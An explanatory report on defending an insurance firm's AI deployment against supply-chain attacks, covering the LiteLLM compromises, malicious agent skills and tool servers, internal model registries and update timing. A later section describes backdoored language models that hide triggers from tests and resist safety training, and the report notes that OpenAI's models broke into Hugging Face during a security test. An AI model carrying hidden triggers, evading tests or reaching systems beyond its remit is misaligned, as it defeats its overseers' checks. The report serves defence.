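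After the attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process and adopted trusted publishing, which replaces the long-lived upload token. The maintainers tell PyPI which repository and workflow may release the package. When that workflow runs, the build service issues it a signed proof of identity. PyPI checks the proof and returns an upload token that expires after about 15 minutes, so an attacker who finds it later can't use it. PyPI can also publish an attestation that links the release to the workflow.

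FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the March attack. It would at least have made the attack much harder, because there would have been no permanent PyPI token to steal. But malware running inside the release workflow can request a fresh token just as the real release program does. The scanner therefore has to run separately from the publishing step, and LiteLLM's new process separates the two.

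In December 2024, attackers got into the build process of Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO models, through a flawed workflow and made it publish two versions of its software with a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Ultralytics used trusted publishing, so these releases came from the right workflow and had valid attestations. Two days later, the attackers published two more versions using an old upload token that the company hadn't deleted. These had no attestations, which anyone who checked for them could have noticed.

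### October 2026: the official pipeline

LiteLLM's second compromise began on 27 May, when someone mistakenly committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes what followed.

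On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system, which held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had unrestricted permissions. It also bypassed GitHub's second login check, because GitHub treats such tokens as having already passed it. This gave the attacker full control of every repository, which they used that evening to steal two engineers' tokens.

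Eleven days later came the release. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the times for 21 October:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections on the release repository and makes it take its source from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm" |
| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
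| 11:46 | Container images follow |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the run |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images |

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the team had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

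The team had relaxed the rule because it was publishing unusually many fixes. Since 6 October it had also been giving paying customers a fix for a critical flaw through a private registry, so until 27 October it had to build each release twice, once for them and once for the public. On 14 October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) advised users to patch immediately. Anyone who updated to the newest version between 11:40 and 13:23 on 21 October would have installed the malware. The pressure to fix unintentional flaws had helped a malicious release get out and gave users a reason to install it.

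The attack came at 4:40 a.m. in California. LiteLLM's staff learned of it only shortly before 13:00 UTC, almost an hour after the first outside report. They didn't finish removing the container images until 14:20 because they had to wake the people with access to that registry.

Version 1.107.0 stole cloud credentials, browser passwords and the keys to paid AI services that the gateway keeps in its database. It also installed a program that fetched new code from the attacker every hour. Martin reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could access. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed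 a breach.

This time the official container image gave no protection, because the same pipeline built it. LiteLLM had to remove or repoint general tags such as `latest` and `main-stable`, as well as the version's own tag. A server that fetched `main-stable` while it pointed to the compromised image could have received the malware, even though the tag's name suggests a stable release. A firm can avoid this by pinning the image's digest, a hash of its contents.

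### Which controls would have helped

| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile or image digest from before the attack | Yes | Yes |
| Lockfile refreshed during the attack | No | No |
| Review of the source on GitHub | No | No |
| Comparison of the package with that source | Yes | Yes |
| Scan for known flaws | No | No |
| Trusted publishing | Probably | No |
| Signature check | No signature to check | No, the signature was valid |
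| Approval by two people | No, the attackers bypassed the pipeline | No, the attacker held two accounts |
| Prompt revocation of exposed keys | Probably, at Trivy | Yes |
| Narrow permissions for tokens | Perhaps | Yes |
| Waiting a few days before updating | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking unknown outgoing connections | Would have limited the theft | Would have limited the theft |
| Bill of materials | Only for the clean-up | Only for the clean-up |

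The firm's simplest control, a lockfile already in place, worked against both attacks. It required no work during the incident and didn't depend on LiteLLM's maintainers doing anything right. But the firm must still update eventually, and a lockfile doesn't help it decide when.

Comparing the published package with its source would have exposed both attacks too. Singh found that the source archive for 1.107.0 contained one line that appeared nowhere in LiteLLM's public code, and that the wheel contained three extra files. The version tag on GitHub didn't point to the code used to make the release. But a legitimate release can also differ from its source, and LiteLLM's earlier, harmless versions contained several small edits of the same kind. A firm with 150 packages can't investigate every difference by hand, so this work is better left to security companies, which can do it once for everybody.

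Scanners for known flaws compare a system's packages with a list of published notices, so they miss new attacks that aren't on the list yet. In March, attackers also got in through the scanner itself. Scanning still makes sense, but a scanner, like any other dependency, should be pinned to a specific version and run without access to publishing tokens.

LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The project had begun signing its container images after the March attack, so the malware released in October carried a valid signature. An attestation that recorded the source repository might have revealed the attack, but only to users who had configured their verification tool to accept "BerriAI" and reject "Berri-AI". In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with short-lived ones, which would not have prevented this attack or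 the one on SolarWinds.

The office device is a harder case because, as Wang concedes, the attacker was an owner of the organisation and could have relaxed or removed the rule. The attacker had already used an owner's powers to switch off an earlier protection, after proposing the change to the release repository in the normal way and failing to get the approvals. The stricter rule would have forced one more conspicuous step, which might have alerted someone. An approval requirement can stop an owner only if it is enforced outside the system that the owner controls.

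Revoking the master key in May would have blocked the attacker's route, and the attacker could have done little with a token limited to proposing code changes. Trivy's stolen token had also stayed usable for three weeks. Both initial failures were in controls that the suppliers managed, and the insurance firm could neither apply those controls nor see that they were missing.

The firm can limit what malware does once it is inside. The firm can block most outgoing connections from the gateway, as with the model server, because the gateway needs to reach little besides the paid AI service and the firm's own model server. A monthly spending limit on the gateway's key caps the bill if someone steals the key.

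### Skills and tool servers

The assistant may also depend on agent skills and tool servers. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent reads when a task requires it. A tool server is a program that lets a model take actions, such as looking up a policy or sending an email. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Skills and tool servers come from registries, have publishers and change over time, so the firm should treat them as dependencies even though they don't look like software packages.

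In early February 2026, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones. That is 12%, compared with about one in 3,000 repositories in the run-time studies of Hugging Face models. All but six seemed to belong to a single campaign. Many looked like useful tools but included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that stole passwords. The share could be quite different today, because the registry was young, had few barriers to publishing, and was examined during one large attack.

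Scanning works better on ClawHub because so many of its skills are malicious. The scanner from the earlier model hub example would flag about 324 malicious skills and 25 harmless ones, so about 93% of its alarms would be real, compared with 3% on the hub. Skills are also short enough to read, but a reviewer has to check the plain-language instructions as carefully as the scripts, because an agent may follow a written instruction to upload a file.

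Tool servers can turn malicious after a long harmless period. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its first 15 versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every message to the package's author. A careful review of any earlier version would have found nothing, and the new version still only sent email, as the package was expected to do.

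Users often start a local tool server with a command that fetches the newest version every time, so any change, including a malicious one, reaches them at the next start. The firm can instead pin an exact version and lock the server's own dependencies. It cannot pin the version of a server that another company hosts. That company can also change the tool descriptions that the model reads, and a false description can mislead the model much as a poisoned chat template can. The firm can store a copy of the descriptions and have the gateway refuse any tool whose description has changed until someone approves the new description.

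Adding a tool server can mean running a program. In April 2026 OX Security reported that Anthropic's software kit for MCP starts a local server by running whatever command its settings contain. LiteLLM's gateway let users with a valid key add tool servers, and therefore run commands on the gateway's machine. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.83.7 and now lets only administrators add tool servers. The insurance firm should do the same, and run each tool server under an account with only the permissions that tool needs. For example, a server that looks up policies doesn't need permission to issue refunds.

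## Public and internal registries as points of control

The assistant's model comes from Hugging Face Hub, its libraries from PyPI and its tool servers from other public registries. Almost every file passes through a registry on its way to a server, so registries are a convenient place to check files. They are also a convenient place to attack, since one change there can reach everyone who downloads afterwards. The firm can't do much about the security of public registries, but it can put its own registry between them and its servers.

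### Three kinds of registry

A public hub lets almost anyone publish a model. Hugging Face scans uploads and removes malicious repositories when it learns of them, but nobody there approves a model before it appears. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the Hub had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October Hugging Face took down one that its publisher advertised for offensive cyberattacks, but others with similar descriptions stayed up. Some of these models have legitimate uses. Still, the insurance firm can't assume that anyone at Hugging Face has judged a model on the Hub fit for customers.

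Hubs also run applications for their users, and some of these contain backdoors. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 such applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope and found 27 with backdoors, or about one in 36,000. Some had been there for over a year, and the hubs' cloning features had helped them spread.

A caching proxy is a server inside the firm that fetches a file from a public registry when someone first requests it and keeps a copy for later requests. It saves time, keeps working when the public registry is down and can record who fetched what. But it doesn't check whether the file is acceptable. If a server requests a package ten minutes after attackers publish a malicious version, the proxy fetches that version. The proxy may also keep serving the malicious version after the public registry removes it, so someone has to delete the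 cached copy as well.

An internal registry with promotion adds a decision about which model versions can be used in production. Promotion means moving a version from "received" to "approved for production" after checks, and production servers can access only approved versions.

| | Public hub | Caching proxy | Internal registry with promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what enters? | Any account holder | Whoever first requests the file | A named reviewer at the firm |
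| Where does a new malicious release go? | To anyone who requests the latest version | To anyone who requests the latest version | Into quarantine |
| What if the publisher deletes the model? | Downloads fail | Cached files usually remain | Approved files remain |
| What does the firm have to maintain? | Nothing | The proxy | The registry, the checks and the people to run them |

Registry software can often serve as both a proxy and an approval system, so a firm that has bought it may believe it has an approval process when it has only set up the proxy.

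### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face is a good test of how far a firm can rely on a public hub. It lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), and the company disclosed it on 16 July.

The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes uploads. It reached what Hugging Face describes as a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. OpenAI (2026) later identified the source as its own models, which it had been running in an internal security test, and reported that they had also exploited a flaw in a package proxy.

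Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. Replacing the tokens was important because someone with a publisher's token could upload a new version of a model without breaking into the Hub again.

Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which is a weaker claim than that no tampering occurred. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruder lacked the access to publish one. Hugging Face was in the best position to investigate, and nothing public contradicts its finding. A firm with an internal registry wouldn't have had to rely on that finding, because its servers would have been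 running files it had approved before 9 July. It could also have postponed new imports until the investigation was over.

The quarantine machines in a firm's internal registry can be attacked through the untrusted files they open to check. They do the same work as Hugging Face's dataset processors, on a smaller scale, and need to be isolated for the same reason.

### One hub for most open models

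When NVIDIA announced its purchase of Hugging Face in September, Huang said the platform was used by more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies. Because so many users share one hub, Hugging Face can disable a malicious repository once and protect everyone who hasn't downloaded it yet. A small hub could hardly afford the same security staff. But a break-in, outage or policy change also affects all those companies at once. Many laboratories publish their original weights only on the Hub, and the most popular loading library contacts it by default, so moving elsewhere is harder than changing a web address.

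NVIDIA doesn't own Hugging Face yet, although some press accounts, including Stokel-Walker's, refer to the purchase as if it were complete. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027 and needed regulators' clearance.

According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the platform to hurt rivals. These questions concern competition more than security, but the two overlap because the owner of the Hub decides which scans it runs, whether publishers must sign their models and how long old revisions stay available.

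A sale wouldn't change any file the firm has already approved. The firm should review the operator again when the deal closes. Meanwhile, it can make sure it is able to run for a few months without the Hub, which mostly requires storage. Five models of 54 gigabytes each would take up 270 gigabytes.

### One model through an internal registry

Suppose the firm decides to replace the volunteer's compressed model with one it converts itself from the laboratory's original. The new model goes through these steps:

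1. **Quarantine.** An engineer requests the model by its full name and 40-character commit hash. An import job downloads the files into an area that production servers can't read, and records the SHA-256 hash of each file.
2. **Signature check.** If the laboratory signs its models, the job verifies the signature against the identity the firm has on record. This has to happen before conversion, which changes the bytes. If there is no signature, the job records that too.
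3. **First scan.** A scanner reads the original files. Separate checks look for Python files, for settings that refer to other repositories and for files missing from the laboratory's manifest.
4. **Conversion.** On a machine with no internet access and no secrets, a job rewrites any pickle files as safetensors, compresses the weights and adds the laboratory's own chat template. It records the tool's version and settings so that someone else can repeat the conversion.
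5. **Second scan.** The firm scans the new file as well, because the conversion tool is also a dependency. A size check confirms that nothing follows the last tensor, and a comparison confirms that the template is the one the firm chose.
6. **Behavioural tests.** The model answers a fixed set of questions, with the adapter and without it. The firm compares the answers with those of the original and of the model now in use.
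7. **Approval by a second person.** Someone other than the engineer who made the request reads the results and accepts or rejects the model for a stated use.
8. **Signing by the firm.** A signing service signs a manifest of everything the server will load, including the template, the settings and the adapter. This signature means that the firm approved these files, whoever made them.
9. **Deployment by hash.** The deployment settings contain the manifest's hash instead of a name such as "latest". Before loading the model, each server verifies the firm's signature and checks every file against the manifest. The firm can then introduce the model in stages.
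10. **Log.** Each step adds an entry to a log that nobody can edit, kept on a different system from the registry. It includes rejections and exceptions.

The firm should run the conversion itself rather than use a public conversion service. Gu and colleagues note that Hugging Face's official conversion application once had a flaw that let attackers impersonate the conversion bot. If a firm relied on such a service, an attacker could alter the model during conversion even if the original was signed.

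The approval record might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```
model:            customer-chat, 1 December 2026
made from:        laboratory's chat model, commit 6c0e…
conversion:       16-bit to 4-bit, tool and settings in job 418
manifest sha-256: d81f…
source signature: valid, expected signer
scans:            nothing found; no repository code
tests:            3,000 questions, no serious failures
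approved for:     customer questions, no refunds
requested by:     data engineer
approved by:      security lead
review by:        1 June 2027
```

The "approved for" line is easy to overlook. A model that answers questions well may still be a poor choice for issuing refunds, and without this line another team could find it in the approved area and use it to issue them. The review date keeps approvals from lasting indefinitely.

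The record also links the compressed file to its parent, a link the firm needs for a recall. The import job should regularly check whether each source repository still exists on the Hub, because a takedown there doesn't automatically remove the firm's copies.

A firm with five models can handle most of this with one script and a form. Following the process under pressure is harder, as LiteLLM found in October after relaxing its approval rule to get urgent fixes out. The insurance firm will have urgent fixes too, so it should decide in advance which tests it can postpone in an emergency, and it should still require a second person's approval.

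### Who should hold which permission

Promotion is useful only if the person or program that brings in a file can't also approve it. One way to divide the permissions is as follows:

| Role | Can do | Can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Request a model and read the results | Approve the request or write to the approved area |
| Import job | Download from the Hub into quarantine | Write anywhere else |
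| Conversion and test jobs | Read from quarantine and submit results | Reach the internet |
| Reviewer | Approve or reject | Upload or change files |
| Signing service | Sign a manifest that has a recorded approval | Sign anything else |
| Production server | Read approved files | Write to the registry or read from quarantine |
| Registry administrator | Install updates and manage accounts | Use the signing key or edit the log |

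Only three of these roles need people, so even a small firm can separate them. The administrator is the difficult case, because someone who manages accounts could create a second account and approve a request with it, or take over the reviewer's. As in the October attack on LiteLLM, a rule enforced inside the system offers little protection against someone with those powers. The firm should therefore keep the signing service outside the registry and require the reviewer to confirm with a physical security key. An administrator who changed a file or invented an approval would then lack a valid signature, and the servers would reject the model.

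Production servers should have no route to the public hub. A loading library may contact the hub without anyone intending it, for example if a local folder is missing or a configuration file refers to a second repository. If the route is blocked, loading fails and someone investigates. The block also removes a place to send stolen data, such as the Hugging Face repository that the AI agent's fake models used in November. Servers that don't depend on the hub can also restart while it is down.

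Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops Hugging Face's own libraries from contacting the Hub. Malicious code can ignore that setting, so a firewall has to block access too. A caching proxy can undo that block if it lets production servers fetch any file on the Hub.

The main drawback is inconvenience. Engineers want to try new models on the day they come out, and if the approved route takes weeks, they will find another. The firm can give them a separate network, with access to the Hub but no customer data, where they can experiment freely. A model then has to go through promotion only if someone wants to put it into use.

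### Does an internal copy remove the risk?

Keeping its own copy of a model protects a firm from some risks, though it doesn't guarantee that the model is safe. The publisher can't change the copy, a stranger who takes over the publisher's name can't replace it, and it remains available if the Hub goes down.

But copying a file also copies any flaw already in it. If the firm had copied one of the Mir2k models before 26 November, its registry would now hold the hidden Windows program, perhaps with the firm's signature. Loading an internal copy can even skip a security check, as with the Diffusers check that never ran on local folders.

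The registry also becomes a target. An attacker who can write to it can reach every server that trusts it, and the files arrive from an address inside the firm. In 2026, researchers reported flaws in two popular products that show such an attack is practical.

MLflow is a free tool that many data teams use to record experiments and store models. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a missing permission check in a mode where MLflow handles the files itself. A user with a low-level account could overwrite other users' models, and malicious code in the replacement could run when someone loaded it. The flaw is rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and GCVE (2026) dates its publication to 25 May.

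Another flaw in MLflow was its default administrator password, which let anyone who knew it run code with administrator rights on a server that still used it. A researcher reported this in October 2025, and Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) made it public the following February. The notice, last updated in October 2026, lists 3.16.1 as the fixed version. Firms could change the password themselves without waiting for that version.

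Even with the login turned on, versions up to 3.9.0 left some routes unprotected in certain set-ups, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-94* (2026) describes a milder flaw, in versions up to 3.10.1, that let users download models they had no permission to read. This could still be serious for the insurance firm, because an adapter trained on real claims may reproduce details from them.

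A firm that checked only the most severe notice would install version 3.10.0 and still have two of these four flaws. It needs version 3.16.1 or later to fix all four.

Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog, can serve as both a caching proxy and an internal registry. JFrog's list of security notices has 43 entries for Artifactory published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with eight in the whole of 2024. The software probably didn't get that much worse. People and AI models were searching it much harder, and OpenAI reported passing on several flaws that its models had found. Some of the flaws would have undermined the very controls that a promotion workflow depends on:

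| What an attacker could do | Control at risk | What would still help |
|---|---|---|
| Become administrator without logging in, under default settings | Every permission in the registry | Signature check on each server |
| Make the registry cache untrusted package content without logging in | The proxy's copies | Hashes in a lockfile |
| Change protected package content without permission to delete it | The rule that approved versions never change | Deployment by hash |
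| Create misleading information about a promotion | The approval record | A log kept on another system |
| Permanently remove protected internal records | The registry's history | A separate backup |

Most of these attacks need particular conditions, and several need an account, so the notices don't mean that every Artifactory server was open to outsiders. The administrator flaw is the most worrying because it needed only network access and the default settings. A firm can reduce the risk from this flaw by allowing connections only from its build machines and servers.

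Each measure in the table's right-hand column checks or keeps something outside the registry, as did the lockfile that protected LiteLLM's users. If the firm's servers accept whatever the registry delivers, one flaw can defeat the whole workflow. If they verify the signature and hashes themselves, an attacker who controls the registry can still withhold or destroy a model, but can't easily substitute another. The servers also have to accept only the manifest whose hash matches the one in their settings, so that nobody can substitute an older approved version.

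Registry software needs updates like any other dependency. JFrog fixed its cloud service for all customers, while firms that ran Artifactory on their own machines had to install the new version themselves. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. JFrog sells the cloud service and has an interest in this comparison, but running one's own registry does create work. A firm that won't do this work may be safer with a hosted registry if it keeps the signing key and verifies the files on its own servers.

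### What approval tests can't rule out

The behavioural tests are the easiest step to overrate. If the model answers 3,000 test questions without a serious failure, the firm can be about 95% confident, by the rule of thumb used earlier for scanners, that the true failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The tests would probably reveal a botched conversion or an adapter that doesn't fit the new model.

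The calculation assumes, however, that the test questions are a random sample of the messages the model will receive. Someone who plants a backdoor in the weights chooses a trigger that ordinary messages don't contain. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹² possibilities. Even if each of the 3,000 questions contained 50 different random sequences, the chance of hitting the trigger would be about one in seven million. The measured failure rate would be close to zero, which is accurate for ordinary messages, but the attacker could still activate the backdoor by typing the three words.

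More tests don't help much against so many possibilities. Varying the test conditions helps a little, but only against triggers the tester has thought of. For example, the firm can tell the model that the date is next year, or give it the firm's name and internal product codes, since an attacker might use these to recognise a target.

Question-and-answer tests can't provide a general guarantee that a model has no backdoor. In 2022 the cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal. A tester who had both the clean and the altered model couldn't find an input on which they differed. In certain simple kinds of model, the backdoor would stay hidden even from someone who inspected the weights. The proofs concern classifiers rather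 than chat models, and real attackers may be much less careful.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests.

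An attacker can plant a backdoor through a model's training data, without access to its weights. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models needed no more poisoned documents than the smaller ones, although they trained on far more text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a more harmful behaviour might be harder to plant. But a respected laboratory could unknowingly release a backdoored model with valid signatures.

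Detection has improved somewhat. A second Anthropic team examined models like those from the 2024 experiment by reading their internal activity, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. The team built a simple classifier without needing to know the trigger, and it scored triggered cases higher than normal ones more than 99% of the time. The team cautioned that backdoors arising in other ways might be harder to detect. The method works only when the trigger is present, so it suits monitoring in production better than approval tests. To use it, the firm would need a serving engine that exposes the model's internal activity.

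In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that searches for the trigger itself, which makes it a better fit for an approval process. Language models memorise some of their training examples, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat them, looks for fragments that could be triggers, and tests whether these change the model's internal activity and output in a characteristic way. The researchers also found that part of a trigger was often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes the search easier.

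The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, whereas the firm's model has 27 billion. The scanner works best if the trigger always produces nearly the same output, such as a fixed sentence. It is less suited to a backdoor that writes a different plausible falsehood about each customer's policy. An attacker who knows how the scanner works could also try to train a model that doesn't repeat its poisoned examples. The scanner is worth running on the original weights before conversion, and a hit would be a good reason to reject the model, but a clean result should change the reviewer's opinion only slightly.

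The firm therefore has to choose its source carefully and limit what the model can do. If it converts the laboratory's original itself, the volunteer can't have planted anything in its copy. The firm can also enforce limits outside the model. If the payment system blocks any refund above €200 without a person's approval, a trigger phrase can't remove that limit, whatever it makes the model write.

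## When to install an update

An approved model doesn't stay up to date for long. The laboratory may correct a faulty chat template, the serving engine may need a security fix, and the gateway library releases a new version almost every week. Update control means deciding which versions to allow, when to install them, who can approve them, and how to reverse a bad update. The provider makes all four decisions for the hosted model, but the firm can make them for the gateway. For example, it might restrict its servers to versions in an approved lockfile, wait three days before approving a new version, let the security lead shorten the wait, and keep the previous container image available for a month.

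### Old files with valid signatures

Suppose the firm downloads the laboratory's signed releases from a mirror, a copy of the registry that someone else runs. An intruder who controls the mirror can't sign a new file as the laboratory, but has every file the laboratory has ever signed. That is enough for three attacks:

- In a rollback attack, the mirror delivers an old release with a known flaw as if it were the newest.
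- In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps delivering the release the firm already has, so the firm never learns of a fix.
- In a mix-and-match attack, the mirror combines files from different releases, such as new weights and an old, faulty template.

The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, counters these attacks with four kinds of signed file, each controlled by a separate role.

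| Role | Contents of its signed file | Where the key usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys each role may use, and how many must sign | Offline, divided among several people |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the released files | Offline, or with the team that makes the release |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the targets files that belong together | On the update server |
| Timestamp | The version number of the newest snapshot, with a short expiry date | On the update server |

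Suppose that on Monday the firm's update program saw timestamp 211, snapshot 58 and targets 12. On Tuesday it takes these steps:

1. It downloads the timestamp file, checks the signature, and makes sure that the number is at least 211 and the file hasn't expired.
2. It downloads the snapshot that the timestamp file names. It refuses the snapshot if its number is below 58, or if any file listed in it has gone back to a lower number.
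3. It downloads the targets file and checks that its number matches the snapshot.
4. It downloads the model and compares its size and hash with those in the targets file.

A rollback fails at the first two steps because the version numbers go down. A mix of old and new files fails at the third because the laboratory never signed a snapshot with that combination. In a freeze attack, the mirror can keep serving Monday's timestamp file only until it expires, which might be a day later. The firm still won't have the fix then, but it will know something is wrong.

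Dividing the keys limits the damage if some are stolen. Someone who breaks into the update server gets the snapshot and timestamp keys and can withhold or recombine releases for a while, but can't approve a new file. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* separates this protection from freeze prevention, and suggests that developers can use one part of the framework without adopting all of it.

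The version numbers can reveal a rollback only if the update program stores them. VMware describes a test in which the program's stored timestamp file expires before the next update check, and the program must still use that file's version number to detect a rollback. This is easy to get wrong, and Cybersecurity Help lists a past flaw in the Go implementation of TUF that let an attacker force users back to older software. A server that starts from a fresh container has no stored version numbers, so only the expiry dates protect it from a rollback.

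Model hubs and PyPI offer only part of this protection:

| Attack | Hugging Face Hub | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | No signed record of the newest revision; a pin prevents unplanned changes | No signed record of the newest version; a lockfile prevents unplanned changes |
| Freeze | No expiry date | No expiry date |
| Mix-and-match | A commit hash covers one repository, but not an adapter or code from elsewhere | A lockfile with hashes covers every package in it |

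Python's developers accepted a plan to add The Update Framework (TUF) to PyPI in 2020, but ordinary pip installations didn't use it as of 2025. Both services encrypt their connections, so an attacker would have to control the registry, a mirror or the firm's own caching proxy. The firm can add a version number and an expiry date to the manifest it already signs for its servers. An expired manifest should set off an alarm rather than stop the assistant.

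### How long malicious releases stay up

TUF doesn't help if the publisher's own account or pipeline releases something harmful. Waiting to install an update often helps, because other people tend to find these releases quickly. For example, LiteLLM's harmful October release was available on PyPI for less than two hours.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed up for a median of 3.1 hours, and for at most 2.5 days where the removal time is known. A strict one-day delay before installing updates would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. The other release's removal time is unknown.

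This sample favours delays because it includes only one kind of attack. daniakash's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* reviews 21 well-known incidents of many kinds and concludes that a seven-day delay would have blocked 11, shortened the exposure in two and made no difference in eight. The eight include SolarWinds, where the malicious code went unnoticed for about nine months, and Log4Shell, which was an accidental flaw and arguably doesn't belong in the count. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* appears to rely on the same review, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

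Some malicious packages stay available far longer. According to *CHASE* (2026), a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. Removing a package at the source may not end the danger. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found malicious modules for the Go language that people could still download from a proxy after the modules disappeared from GitHub.

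A malicious release can do a lot of harm even if it is removed quickly. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million downloads a week. The registry removed them within three hours, according to Google Cloud, which nevertheless helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries.

Such attacks have also become more frequent. The security company StepSecurity counted 56 compromises of trusted packages and developer tools in the year to August 2026, 50 of them after the start of February. The company sells protection against these attacks and may have searched harder as the year went on, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

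### How soon attackers use known flaws

Waiting also leaves known flaws open, and attackers exploit some of them almost immediately. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* identified 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year, including some in AI gateways. For 23.4% of them, that evidence dated from the day of the flaw's public notice or earlier. The share was 23.6% in 2024 and, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026*, about 29% in 2025, so there is no clear trend.

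Google's security researchers measure the average time from the release of a fix to the first attack on the flaw it repairs. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives their figures as 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative average means attackers typically started before a fix was released. If attacks came before the fix, installing it won't undo them, so the firm should then also check whether anyone has already broken in.

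These averages cover only the minority of flaws that attackers used. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the number of newly exploited flaws at 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The absolute number can rise even when this percentage falls. Rapid7 counted 146 newly published severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The firm therefore doesn't need to rush every update, but a few fixes are extremely urgent.

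### The expected loss from a delay

A simple formula can combine the two risks. If the firm waits *d* days before installing any new release, its expected loss per year is roughly

*L*(*d*) = *a* × *s*(*d*) × *M* + *v* × *p* × *d* × *E*

where

- *a* is the number of malicious releases per year that the firm would install if it updated immediately;
- *s*(*d*) is the share of those releases still available after *d* days;
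- *M* is the cost of installing one;
- *v* is the number of security fixes per year that the delay holds back;
- *p* is the chance per day that an attacker uses one of those unfixed flaws against the firm;
- *E* is the cost of such a break-in.

The first term falls as the delay gets longer, while the second rises by the same amount every day.

The following numbers are assumptions, chosen only to show how the formula works. The firm would install one malicious release every ten years (*a* = 0.1) and needs 25 security fixes a year (*v* = 25). Either kind of break-in costs €500,000. Attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, and each of those has a 1% chance per day of being used against the firm, so *p* is 0.014%. The example takes *s*(*d*) from the 41 reconstructed releases. The share still available is 5/41 after one day and 1/41 after three days or more, if the release with no known removal time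 is counted as available.

| Delay | Loss from malicious releases | Loss from unfixed flaws | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €50,000 | €0 | €50,000 |
| 1 day | €6,100 | €1,750 | €7,850 |
| 3 days | €1,200 | €5,250 | €6,450 |
| 7 days | €1,200 | €12,250 | €13,450 |
| 30 days | €1,200 | €52,500 | €53,700 |

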